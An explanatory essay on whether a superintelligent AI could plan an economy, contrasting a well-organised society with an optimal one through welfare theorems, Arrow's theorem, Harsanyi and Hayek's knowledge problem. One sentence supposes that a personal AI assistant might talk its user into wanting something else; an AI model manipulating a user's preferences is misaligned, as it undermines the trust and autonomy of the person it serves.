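# Would superintelligent AI organise society well, and how would that differ from making society optimal?

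## What it means to organise a society and what it means to optimise one

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in every cognitive domain. None exists yet, but some of the world's biggest companies are racing to build it, and the philosopher William MacAskill complains in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that almost nobody has set out a positive vision of what should come afterwards. One hope is that such a system would run society better than people do, matching workers to jobs and goods to people, wasting less, and catching mistakes sooner than markets, governments and firms do today. This hope conflates organising society well with making it optimal. A society can be well organised without being close to the best one possible, and evidence that a superintelligence would organise society well is often not evidence that it would make society optimal.

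Economists spent much of the twentieth century on an earlier version of this question, in the socialist calculation debate. They disagreed about what a planner could achieve. A planner is any single authority, human or machine, that decides what an economy produces and who gets it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises the debate. Ludwig von Mises argued from 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production, no genuine prices for capital goods can form, so a planner cannot allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s and 1940s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that the knowledge such a board needs is scattered among millions of people and no single mind will ever hold it all. After the Soviet bloc lost, the question came to seem uninteresting, according to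 *Max* (Parson, 2020).

Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the Financial Times, revived this idea in August 2026. He suggested that if AI fulfils at least part of its promise, it could become "the handmaid of the socialist planned economy" that many people dreamt of in the last century and that was, in his view, never realistic until now. This is according to the extract in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), published by INDEP, a network that promotes democratic economic planning. Parson had worked through the idea six years earlier, and Acemoglu (2023) had already suggested that AI might change the force of Hayek's critique. Sandbu's version drew a run of replies, many of them hostile. Kommersant's *Коммунизм на открытом коде*, relaying The Economist, describes China's own discussion of "AI communism", a planned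 economy in which software takes the place of officials.

### Three tasks in one question

Coordinating work means getting people's plans to fit together. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, borrow Adam Smith's example of a woollen coat, which takes farmers, spinners, dyers, merchants and shipbuilders to make, though no single mind directs them all. Coordination has worked if the wool reaches the spinner roughly when she needs it.

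Distributing goods is a separate task from producing them. A town could make coats smoothly and still leave half its people cold. Economists use the word "allocation" to cover both tasks. An allocation is a complete statement of which resources go to which uses and which goods go to which people.

Then somebody has to decide which of the possible allocations is best. Knowing everything about wool does not help much, because the answer depends on whose warmth counts and how much.

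In a market economy, prices do much of the first two tasks at once. Etienne's *F.A. Hayek* summarises Hayek's example of a tin shortage. The price of tin rises, and thousands of people use less of it or switch to something else, although almost none of them know whether a mine collapsed or somebody found a new use for the metal. The price rise coordinates their use of tin without a meeting or a plan. It also settles who goes without, who will tend to be those with the least money or the least need. That result depends on what people owned and wanted at the start, and nobody chose it as the best one.

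Sandbu's central claim is about information. In a scathing reply, *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, Streetwise Professor quotes him as saying that AI holds out the promise of "transcending price information altogether", by predicting who wants or needs what and who can produce it at what cost. If he is right, a planner with those predictions would have most of what it needs to coordinate work and some of what it needs to distribute goods, but it would still have no ranking of outcomes. Streetwise Professor raises this problem in passing when he asks "by whom?" about Lange and Lerner's view that a planner could reach a more socially desirable allocation than the market does.

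### Good enough and best

A society is well organised if people's plans fit together, basic needs are met, little is wasted and mistakes get corrected. Many quite different societies could meet this threshold. An optimal society is the feasible society that ranks highest by a stated objective, so a different objective may make a different society optimal.

In a hypothetical city, flour reaches the bakeries before dawn, shops mark down yesterday's bread, little food spoils, and when a shelf empties somebody notices and reorders. The city has two districts of equal size, Hill and River. The table lists four food allocations that the city could achieve, with a made-up score for how well people in each district would eat under each one. A score of 4 means that everybody in the district has a decent diet.

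| Allocation | Hill | River | Sum of scores | Score of the worse-off district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 8 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Better lorry routes | 8 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| More fresh food to Hill | 11 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 |

Both districts score at least 4 in every row, so the city is well organised in all four if waste stays low and the shops keep correcting their mistakes. Today's allocation is not optimal, though, because better lorry routes would raise River's score by a point without lowering Hill's. This judgement requires no objective beyond "better for somebody and worse for nobody". Economists call an allocation Pareto efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Today's allocation is not Pareto efficient, but the other three are, at least among these four, since any move between them hurts one of the districts.

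Efficiency therefore leaves three candidates standing. To choose among them the city needs a social welfare function, which is a rule that turns everyone's wellbeing into one ranking of social outcomes. If the rule is to add up the scores, the city should send more fresh food to Hill. If the rule is to look only at the worse-off district, it should go for equal shares. Nothing about the farms, the lorries or anybody's appetite differs between those two verdicts. (Adding scores also assumes that a point in Hill is worth the same as a point in River, and plenty of economists would object to that.)

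An optimal society can also fail the modest test. A fifth allocation might give 14 to Hill and 2 to River. Its sum of 16 is the highest yet, so the adding-up rule ranks it first, but people in River no longer get a decent diet. A planner that followed this rule perfectly could turn a well-organised city into a badly organised one. This seems to be the main reason to keep the two ideas apart when the planner is very capable, because the better it is at optimising, the more the choice of rule matters.

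The two standards also call for different kinds of checking. You can check whether a city is well organised by looking for hunger, spoilage and shelves that stay empty. Checking whether it is optimal requires the ranking rule and a list of everything the city could have done instead, and nobody has that list. Hayek opened his 1945 essay with this point. He wrote that if we had all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but he did not think anyone would ever be in that position.

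People on both sides of the 2026 argument switch between asking whether a society is well organised and asking whether it is optimal. Boboc, in *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?*, describes the hope as "optimal central plans for the economy as a whole" and argues that no computer could find them. He may well be right, but a planner might still keep a city fed without finding the optimum, and real markets do not find it either. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* argues that coordination emerges from billions of people adjusting to one another under rules such as property rights, not from computing an optimal answer. If so, a city can be well organised without anyone optimising it, which is roughly how cities are fed now.

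### Four jobs an AI could have

"Would AI run society well?" also leaves open what the AI's job is. Parson's thought experiment is the most careful attempt to specify it. He imagines an AI called Max with unlimited computing ability and asks what it would do. He assumes that people still choose what to buy, that many of them still work, and that goods are still scarce. Parson argues that scarcity would persist even with such a powerful AI, since materials will run short and no amount of production can give everyone things like high status, which people want precisely because others don't have them.

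Max could be a planner that issues orders, a version Parson calls "Quantity Max". The bakery gets flour on a fixed schedule and a quota of loaves to bake, and by assumption all the quantities in the economy match. Parson still expects trouble, because the baker has her own interests and knows things that Max does not. She can bake worse loaves or divert some of the flour. Max could make its orders stricter, but only by giving up whatever made it worth having a human baker. Parson concludes that no amount of computing power would solve this problem. His conclusion assumes that people still run the bakeries. If the planner's own machines did the baking, the objection would be much weaker.

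Or Max could be an authority that sets prices or taxes. "Price Max" fixes the price of every good, including what firms sell to each other, and lets firms keep enough of their profit to care about it. The baker now has a reason to bake well and waste little. But Max has to suppress black markets and gather the information that market prices would otherwise have revealed. Parson regards data as the weakest part of his scheme. So he proposes "Pigovian Max", after the economist Arthur Pigou's idea of taxing people for the harm that their dealings do to outsiders. Buyers and sellers agree on their own price, and Max adds a tax or a subsidy at the till, which the shopper sees before buying. In the food case, the price of vegetables might leave out the harm from fertiliser that washes into somebody else's drinking water, and Max would add a tax to account for it. Parson lists farm products and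 water among the goods whose prices Max could correct, and he finds this version the most promising.

A more modest job for the AI is to advise human institutions. The AI recommends, and a council, a ministry or a supermarket's buying department decides and is responsible for the result. Parson describes present uses of AI in much this way, as software that advises, assists or replaces somebody in a decision that was already being made. How much good an adviser does depends on how far the institution follows its advice.

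Finally, many AI agents might trade for their owners with nobody in charge. Parson imagines something close to this, in which firms under AI managers pursue their own enrichment and bargain with Max on a fairly equal footing. Without Max, this would be a market in which AI agents bargain for farmers, shops and households. It might coordinate work very well, but it would use no social welfare function, owners with more money would still get more, and prices would still leave out the harm from the fertiliser.

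An answer for one of these jobs need not hold for another. Hayek's objection that the knowledge is out of reach applies most strongly to the planner that issues orders and the authority that fixes every price. It applies less to an authority that only adjusts market prices, although that authority still has to work out how much harm the fertiliser does. It barely applies to the trading agents, since each needs to know only its own owner's business. Kirill Pshinnik, the co-founder of an online university, tells Kommersant that the main question about an AI-run economy is who chooses the system's goals, data and criteria of success. For a planner or a tax authority, that is almost the whole question. The trading agents have no overall goal to choose, and a critic would say that is what is wrong with them.

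### The positions, and what today's AI can tell us

Sandbu argues that AI reopens the case for a planned economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that powerful AI makes centralised decisions more feasible and more efficient, and they expect larger firms and less freedom for local managers. The economist Peter Boettke and Giguère argue that no computer can replace markets, because prices arise from real exchange and do not exist beforehand for an algorithm to collect. MacAskill thinks we should stop designing the ideal society and aim for one that can find its way to good futures.

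These positions conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests. Boettke and Giguère reject AI as an economic planner but mostly don't object to its other uses, and they accept that firms will use it to improve logistics and manage inventories. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formal model describes a headquarters and its local managers, and even a very large firm is very different from a planned economy. MacAskill's target is compatible with almost any view about prices. The AI company Thinking Machines also sides with Boettke. In a passage that DBx (2026) reproduces from the Wall Street Journal, it cites Hayek and attributes the failures of central planning to the nature of productive knowledge rather than a lack of intelligence.

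*AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu by the Dutch pension investor APG, gives a fair layman's list of what AI can do now: build entire websites, review contracts and solve mathematical problems that had defeated researchers for decades. According to Semana's opinion column *¿Terminarán impulsando el socialismo los gigantes de la Inteligencia Artificial?*, OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that 10,000 of its agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the famous problem of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The column also reports suspicions that OpenAI drew on the work of two mathematicians who had spent a year on the problem. Even if OpenAI's claim is true, a proof has a fixed question and a definite standard of success, and finding one doesn't depend on getting information from people who may have reasons to hide it. Organising a city's food supply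 does, because it involves people such as bakers.

All the evidence about how a superintelligence would organise a society is therefore indirect, and how well it applies depends on what kind of evidence it is. A theorem about every possible planner also applies to a superintelligent one if the theorem's premises still hold. Historical evidence is harder to apply. According to an account published by the IMF (2025), Soviet planners could manage standardised operations but faltered when technology was uncertain, partly because they had no benchmark for judging their factories. More computing power would not obviously have given them a benchmark, but a machine that could observe what happened inside every factory might not need one.

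## Theory: what economics proves about efficient and best allocations

The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics describe what ideal markets can achieve without a planner. Such markets have never existed, but the theorems still matter for judging a superintelligent planner, because it could only improve on markets by fixing a failure of real markets or by doing something that even an ideal market would not do.

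### The two welfare theorems

By the first theorem, perfectly competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient allocation. The conditions are demanding. Parson lists full information, no market power (nobody is big enough to move prices) and no externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a deal. There must also be a market for everything people care about, and people must always want a little more of something.

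The proof is short. Suppose the market has settled, and somebody proposes to share out the same goods differently, so that Ana gains and nobody loses. The goods that Ana would get must cost more than she can spend, or she would have bought them already. What anybody else would get must cost at least as much as what they have now. If it cost less, they could have bought it and had money left for a little more. So the proposed bundles together cost more than the goods that people already have. But they are the same goods at the same prices, so no such proposal exists. (A version with factories works in much the same way, since firms have already chosen the most profitable things to make.)

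This proof holds no matter who owned what at the start. If Ana owns everything and Ben has nothing to sell, the market settles immediately with Ana keeping everything. This is efficient, because Ben can only gain if Ana loses. Most people live by selling their work, and Parson's thought experiment assumes that AI has replaced a lot of it. He concludes that wages could then no longer be the main way of distributing income. Even under perfect competition, if machines made most labour nearly worthless, the market could settle with the machines' owners rich and nearly everyone else destitute, and the first theorem would still hold.

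The second theorem looks like the remedy. Under perfect competition, a market can reach any efficient allocation if somebody first transfers the right amount of wealth between people. The theorem also requires, roughly, that production has no large economies of scale and that people prefer a mixture of goods to a lot of one thing. Many people take the theorem to mean that a government can leave prices alone and deal with fairness separately, by redistributing wealth.

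The transfer has to be a lump sum, which means that it cannot depend on anything people can change, such as how much they earn. If it did, people would change their behaviour in response, and some of the efficiency would be lost. So the planner has to know each person's abilities and needs before anybody trades, and it must already have decided which efficient allocation it wants. That leaves little for the market to do except carry out the trades.

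### Ten units for Ana and Ben

Suppose a planner has ten units of a single good to split between Ana and Ben. If Ana gets *a* units, her wellbeing is 2√a. If Ben gets *b* units, his is √b. The square roots mean each extra unit helps a person less than the one before, and the 2 means Ana gets twice as much wellbeing as Ben from the same amount. With only one good, Ana and Ben have nothing to trade afterwards, so the planner's split is the final allocation.

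| Units for Ana, Ben | Ana's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing | Total | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 6.32 | 0 | 6.32 | 0 |
| 8, 2 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 7.07 | 1.41 |
| 5, 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 6.71 | 2.24 |
| 2, 8 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 2.83 |

All four splits are efficient, including the one that leaves Ben with nothing. Total wellbeing is largest when a small extra amount would benefit Ana and Ben equally. The gain per unit is 1/√*a* for Ana and 1/(2√*b*) for Ben, and these are equal when *a* is four times *b*, so Ana gets 8 and Ben gets 2. The worse-off person does best when both have equal wellbeing, which requires 2√*a* = √*b*. Then *b* is four times *a*, so Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 8.

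Suppose that a decent life takes two units. Both of these splits give each person at least that much and waste nothing, and so does every split between them. A planner that only wants this society to be well organised can therefore succeed with quite rough knowledge. To find the optimum, it must know exactly how each person's wellbeing depends on their share, as well as the rule for ranking splits. A superintelligence might estimate the effects on wellbeing better than any ministry could, and it would solve the equations instantly, but neither ability would help it choose between 8, 2 and 2, 8, just as facts about farms and lorries could not settle the choice between Hill and River.

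Economists often use a family of rules that fall in between, with one adjustable number for aversion to inequality. At zero, the rule is to add up wellbeing, and Ana gets 8. At one, the rule is equivalent to multiplying the two scores, and each person gets 5. As the number rises further, Ana's share falls towards 2. Parson wants elected legislators, or perhaps a jury of randomly chosen citizens, to set a number like this for his imaginary AI, Max, along with three others: how much to discount the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how to weigh consumption against things like a clean environment. The advantage is that people could argue in public about four numbers they understand. But Parson worries that many technical steps lie between those numbers and Max's decisions, and that anybody who could slightly bias one of those steps would gain enormous power.

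The 2 in Ana's wellbeing is also questionable, because we can't infer it from anything she does. If her wellbeing were √a instead, she would make exactly the same choices for herself, since doubling all her scores does not change which option scores highest. But the adding-up rule and the worst-off rule would then both give five units to each person, so they disagree only because of the 2.

### Rankings without strengths

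The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that adding one person's wellbeing to another's made no sense. He asked what a society could do using only each person's ranking of the alternatives from best to worst. Majority voting is the obvious method. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third person, Cal, vote on three ways to divide ten units, and each cares only about getting more units.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cal |
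|---|---|---|---|
| Cal goes without | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben goes without | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Ana goes without | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Ana and Cal prefer "Ben goes without" to "Cal goes without", so it wins by two votes to one. But Ben and Cal prefer "Ana goes without" to "Ben goes without", and Ana and Ben prefer "Cal goes without" to "Ana goes without". Each proposal loses to one of the others, so none is best. If they vote on two proposals first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides who goes without.

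The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his result in its modern form, with five conditions on a method for turning people's rankings into one ranking for society:

- The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
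- If everybody prefers one alternative to another, so does society.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society follows whatever everyone else wants.
- Society's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of some third alternative.

If there are more than two alternatives, no method of combining rankings meets all five conditions. The proof does not depend on who or what combines the rankings or how fast, so it applies to a superintelligence that has only rankings to work with. If the superintelligence ignored the rankings and imposed a fixed order of its own, it would violate the unanimity condition whenever everybody disagreed with that order.

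You could deny that a method has to handle every possible set of rankings. For example, three people choosing how warm to keep a shared house might each have a favourite temperature and like others less the further they are from it. With preferences like these and an odd number of voters, majority voting works, and the middle voter's favourite wins. Dividing goods is harder, because Ana, Ben and Cal have ordinary preferences and majority voting still produces a cycle.

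Dropping the condition about third alternatives allows methods such as the Borda count, which gives each alternative points for its place in each person's ranking. But voters can manipulate the Borda count. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, candidate B beats candidate A by 11 points to 10. If a voter who favours A moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 to 9.

The most promising reply is that rankings leave out too much. The Encyclopedia imagines a rich man called Peter and a poor man called Paul. Moving some money from Peter to Paul would please Paul and annoy Peter. If Paul were the rich one, moving money from Peter to Paul would please and annoy the same people. A rule that looked only at who prefers what would have to treat the two transfers alike, which seems absurd. (Arrow's conditions alone don't require a rule that blind, since society could also take people's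 starting wealth into account.)

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly people feel isn't enough on its own to escape the theorem. Strengths of preference also have to be comparable between people, which takes us back to Ana's 2. Voters could instead give each alternative a grade, such as "good" or "poor". Ranking alternatives by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But voters have to mean much the same thing by "good". If their standards might differ widely, a closely related impossibility result applies.

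Parson notes that advances in neuroscience may be starting to make people's preferences and welfare directly observable, and a superintelligence might find measures that predict people's own reports very well. To compare wellbeing between people, somebody would still have to decide that equal readings in two brains count as equal wellbeing, and it is hard to see how further readings could settle that. Rough comparisons are much easier. Almost everybody accepts that a loaf does more for a starving person than for a millionaire. Comparisons like this are enough to judge Peter and Paul, and probably enough to keep everybody above a threshold, but choosing 8, 2 over 7, 3 takes much finer ones.

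### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi thought that rationality alone provides most of the argument for adding up wellbeing. When he published *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* in 1955, the simple sum was out of favour. Abram Bergson had suggested replacing it with any social welfare function that matched a person's own ethical or political judgements. Harsanyi argued that taking risk into account rules out most such functions.

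Harsanyi assumed that each person chooses consistently between gambles, in the sense John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had defined. An economist can then assign every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Harsanyi also assumed that an observer who judges on behalf of society chooses consistently in the same way, and prefers one gamble to another whenever everybody does. (The proof is easiest if the last assumption is instead that the observer is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody is.) It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of everyone else's.

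An example shows why the worst-off rule fails here. Suppose one outcome gives Ana a utility of 4 and Ben 0, and another gives Ana 0 and Ben 4. Under the worst-off rule both outcomes score 0, so a coin toss between them also scores 0 on average. But the toss gives Ana and Ben an average utility of 2 each, so both are indifferent between it and a certain 2 each. The observer should be indifferent too, yet the certain outcome scores 2. Adding up utilities avoids this conflict, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

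The argument doesn't determine the weights. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges this and suggests adding an assumption that everyone is equal. If Ben's wellbeing has a weight of 1, the best split of the ten units is 8, 2. With a weight of 2 it is 5, 5, and with a weight of 4 it is 2, 8, which is also what somebody who cares only about the worse-off person would pick. Equal weights determine the best split only if everybody's utility is already on a common scale, since doubling Ana's scale has the same effect as doubling her weight.

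Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount Sen's deeper objection that Harsanyi's theorems hardly bear on utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles. If two people get the same wellbeing from every amount of money, but one hates risk and the other enjoys it, their utilities will differ. A planner that added those utilities would be dividing goods between them based on their attitudes to risk.

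Peter Diamond attacked the premise about the observer in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two people, Ana and Ben, who need it equally. On Harsanyi's view, giving the dose to Ana is exactly as good as tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. If they are right, a good observer does not always judge gambles by the average value of their outcomes.

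*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what a friendly AI should aim for, defends maximising the sum of utilities without an added term for equality. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought for longer.) It argues that our intuitions about sharing goods are a poor guide to sharing utility. The post has a point, because maximising the sum already favours sharing when each extra unit of goods helps less than the last. If Ana and Ben had the same wellbeing function, they would get five units each. But if Ben gets less out of each unit because of a disability, maximising the sum gives him a quarter of Ana's goods and leaves him with a quarter of her wellbeing, which adds a second disadvantage to his disability. The intuition that this is unfair isn't obviously about goods rather than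 wellbeing.

Harsanyi's theorem gives a planner a good reason to maximise some weighted sum of people's utilities, if the planner wants to be consistent about risk and respect unanimous preferences. The theorem does not determine the weights, which are what most political arguments are about.

### When one condition fails

Real markets often break the first theorem's conditions. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956, in *The General Theory of Second Best*, that if one condition for the optimum cannot hold, the best remaining option will generally break some of the other conditions as well. Meeting more of the conditions may therefore make things worse.

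Suppose a single firm sells all the fertiliser in a valley. When it sells *Q* tonnes, buyers will pay $10 minus $Q for each, so the firm must lower its price to sell more. Each tonne costs $2 to make, and its run-off does $5 of harm to people downstream. The net gain in the table is what the fertiliser is worth to its buyers, minus the cost of making it and the harm it does.

| Situation | Tonnes sold | Net gain |
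|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 4 | $4.00 |
| Competition, no tax | 8 | –$8.00 |
| Monopoly, $5 tax per tonne | 1.5 | $3.38 |
| Competition, $5 tax per tonne | 3 | $4.50 |

The monopolist keeps its price up by selling less, which also limits the pollution. If the government only breaks up the monopoly, output doubles and the valley would be better off with no fertiliser at all. If it only taxes the full harm from the pollution, the firm produces too little. Either reform alone makes things worse, but both together produce the best result.

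If the government can't break up the monopoly, a tax of $2 would lead the firm to sell 3 tonnes, which is the best amount. This tax is well below the $5 of harm, and finding it requires knowing the firm's costs and how buyers respond to prices. Greater intelligence would help with this, provided that it came with the data.

The theorem limits what both sides of the planning debate can argue. Defenders of markets can't use the first welfare theorem to show that a bit more competition always helps, because some other condition of that theorem always fails. A planner that controls only part of an economy can't assume that setting textbook taxes there will improve things. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that such reforms can backfire, not that they usually do, so the effect of each reform has to be calculated separately.

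### Correcting prices

The version of Max that lets people trade and then adds a tax or subsidy would try to repair several conditions across a whole economy at once. Parson wants it to deal with pollution and market power together, as the fertiliser example requires. Firms use too many tricks to keep out rivals for Max to police them all, so Parson would have it adjust prices to take away the excess profits that make the tricks worthwhile. In industries where one big firm is cheapest, Max would stop that firm overcharging, as a utility regulator does. Patents are harder, since they create monopolies on purpose to reward inventors. Parson suggests that Max could pay prizes instead, or add a premium each time somebody used the invention.

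To price a harm, Max has to know what the run-off does to the water and how much people mind. Parson expects Max to be far better than today's regulators at the science. Regulators now estimate how much people mind from surveys and behaviour, using methods he calls quite crude. He thinks Max could at least match these methods and almost certainly improve on them. Alternatively, voters could set a limit on total run-off and leave Max to find the tax that achieves it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes both taxes of this kind and fixed caps on resource use. A cap guarantees the limit if the authorities can enforce it, whereas under a tax the amount depends on how buyers respond.

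AIER, a US free-market think tank, objects that somebody has to decide which effects count as harms. Its example is suburbs, with their big lawns and dependence on cars. Many people think suburbs do a lot of harm to everyone else, others disagree, and no calculation will show who is right. AIER also expects politicians to tell the programmers what to do. Parson shares part of this worry. Taxing firms whose managers make their workers miserable might be reasonable, but it is unclear what would then stop Max from taxing grumpy people or people with unpopular religious beliefs. The objection is powerful if Max has wide discretion, but much weaker if the law confines Max to harms like poisoned water.

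Even a narrow Max would not be neutral between rich and poor. Parson thinks it might not need an explicit social welfare function, because it could add up what everybody would pay to avoid a harm. But people with more money can pay more. If a rich district would pay $500 to keep a smelly factory away and a poor one could pay only $50, this method would put the factory in the poor district, even if people there hate the smell just as much. The net gains in the fertiliser table have the same flaw, because a dollar counts the same in them whoever has it.

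Max could also redistribute directly. If it knew the most that each buyer would pay and the least that each seller would accept, it could charge poor buyers less, pay poor sellers more, and take part of the gain from each deal as tax without preventing the deal. This would achieve much of the redistribution that the second welfare theorem requires, but Max would need to know things that people have good reason to hide. Parson admits that buyers and sellers might manipulate the system or look less hard for good deals, and that they would have almost no privacy from Max. People who could buy cheaply would also be tempted to resell at a profit, unless Max could prevent it.

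### Supplying what people need but cannot pay for

A price correction does little for somebody with no money. O'Neill and colleagues criticise markets for distributing resources according to ability to pay, which is often very unequal, and for responding to wants shaped by advertising rather than to needs. They suggest that artificial general intelligence, which could do almost any intellectual task that a human can, might understand people's needs better than today's institutions and find the least wasteful ways to meet them. Societies could then provide for those needs through universal public services. AI would draw up a range of sustainable policies, and the public would choose between them by direct democracy.

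If Ben is poor, the government could give him money instead of services. Under the conditions of the second welfare theorem, this works at least as well as giving him a fixed bundle, because he knows his own tastes and can buy what he wants. The case for services depends on those conditions failing. People may not know which treatment they need, parents may not spend the money on their children, and people buy things they later regret. Parson accepts that people often don't choose what is best for their wellbeing, but he is much more nervous about letting anybody else decide what is good for them. He proposes a personal AI assistant that learns through conversation what you want on reflection and passes on to Max only what is relevant to your economic life. If you wanted to drink less, Max might raise the price of your next drink without forbidding it. You would have to trust this assistant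 a great deal, and it might also talk you into wanting something else.

Needs also compete for scarce resources. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* is subtitled "Even superintelligence needs a price", which must be right in one sense. A nurse who spends an hour in one clinic can't spend it in another, so a health service has to judge how much good the hour would do elsewhere. Economists call such a figure a shadow price, meaning how much the planner's objective would rise if it had one more unit of the scarce resource. A planner could in principle calculate shadow prices without a market, but only if it had an objective. Needs also don't fully determine an allocation when there is more than enough to meet them. If Ana and Ben each need two of the ten units, their needs don't determine who should have the other six.

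O'Neill and colleagues would leave such choices to voters, which raises Arrow's problem again. When people vote on how to divide things, the outcome can depend on which options are on the list and the order in which they come up, so an AI that drew up the list could have a great deal of power even if people cast every vote. Public deliberation, which O'Neill and colleagues want a lot of, might help. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that it sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the orderly kind on which majority voting works. It seems less likely to help when people are dividing a fixed amount and each person only wants a larger share.

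O'Neill and colleagues also treat the old case against planning as mainly about computation, a problem that advanced AI might solve, but Hayek's objection was about knowledge.

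## Theory: can the necessary knowledge reach a planner?

In his 1920 attack on planning, Ludwig von Mises assumed that the planners meant well and already had a list of final goods that matched what people needed, as Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) recount in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*. He thought they would still fail because, without markets for things like steel and machines, they couldn't tell which ways of producing the final goods were wasteful.

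### Choosing how to build an oven

Suppose a planner wants the city to have as many new bakery ovens as possible. A workshop can build an oven by hand, with one tonne of steel and three days of work, or cast one, with two tonnes of steel and one day of work. An engineer can't tell from the drawings which method is better, because that depends on how scarce steel and workers are, which depends on everything else people want them for.

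Some socialists had proposed valuing goods by the labour time needed to make them, including the time spent making materials such as steel. Mises objected that this method ignored the scarcity of natural resources. If a tonne of steel takes one day to make, the hand-built oven takes four days of labour in total and the cast one takes three, so a planner using this method would choose the cast oven even in a city that has almost run out of iron ore. Market prices put steel and work into the same unit. Mises called these prices "aids to the mind" and thought they could only arise if people owned and traded steel.

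Enrico Barone showed in 1908 that planners who knew all the relevant facts could in principle calculate an efficient plan. If the city has 100 tonnes of steel and 150 days of work, the best plan is 40 hand-built ovens and 30 cast ones, which uses up both. The same calculation gives the shadow prices. One more tonne of steel would allow 0.4 of an extra oven, and one more day of work would allow 0.2.

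Oskar Lange suggested that planners could find such prices by trial and error. In his scheme, people still choose their jobs and what they buy in markets, but a planning board sets the price of steel and tells managers to use the cheapest method at that price. If a tonne of steel costs less than two days' work, every workshop casts its ovens, and the steel runs out while workers stand idle, so the board raises the price. If it costs more than two days' work, every workshop builds by hand and steel piles up, so the board lowers the price. The board can tell which way to move the price by watching its steel stocks, without knowing how to build an oven.

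Many economists thought this had settled the matter. *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, quotes the socialist economist Robert Heilbroner, who remembered that people felt Lange had "decisively won the argument". By 1990 Heilbroner had decided that Mises was right. He changed his mind because of how the Soviet economy had performed, but that economy never ran on Lange's scheme, so his conversion is weak evidence against Lange.

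Barone's calculation assumes that the planner already knows the two ways of building an oven and the quantities of steel and labour. Friedrich Hayek objected in 1982 that economists used the word "data" for facts they merely assumed to exist, and then supposed that a planning agency would have them, without showing how it would get them. Lange's scheme partly avoids this problem because managers keep their own knowledge of ovens. But the board still has to decide what counts as one good with one price, and steel of a particular grade that a workshop needs by Tuesday is not the same good as steel in a distant warehouse next month.

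Hayek's argument mixes three claims: knowledge is scattered among many people, people can't put some of it into words, and some of it doesn't exist until people trade or try something. Greater intelligence and more sensors would help a planner with each of these problems to very different degrees.

### Knowledge scattered among many people

Hayek's examples include a shipper who decides on the spot how to move goods, and a trader who earns a living from small differences between local prices. Their knowledge is mostly about where things are today and who wants them, and no ministry in 1945 could have kept up with that information.

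A computer network can keep up with much of this knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that a retailer's headquarters can now know more than the shopkeeper about Hayek's own examples, such as surplus stock or half-empty lorries. Gmeiner and Harper accept most of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, although they argue that AI planning would fail. They point out that phones and production lines already record a great deal, and that often only the law keeps the records from a planner.

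They are more worried about whether the records are right. If a mill overcounts its flour, the planner sends it too many lorries, other places go short, and the results of both mistakes go into the next plan's data. Managers inside firms have the same problem, but one firm's mistake does less damage. A superintelligence could catch many honest errors, for example by checking the mill's count against its electricity use and the weight of its lorries. It would have more trouble with people who know what the sensors miss and want to mislead it.

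*How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, uses a theorem to defend Hayek against Acemoglu. It reports that Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that no way of reaching efficient outcomes uses less information than competitive markets do, and that Jordan proved in 1982 that every other way uses more. "Information" here means, roughly, how many numbers people must pass to one another before they settle on an allocation. For example, a baker can look at prices and order flour without explaining her recipes, her oven or her customers to anyone.

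These results show that ideal markets use few messages, which mattered a lot when messages went by post. They don't rule out a planner succeeding by using more. If sending and reading a billion numbers takes almost no time or effort, using fewer messages is a much smaller advantage.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot readily put into words or data. Michael Polanyi, the standard source on the subject, observed that excellent cyclists and swimmers are often very bad at describing what they do. A baker may feel when dough is ready without being able to say how she knows.

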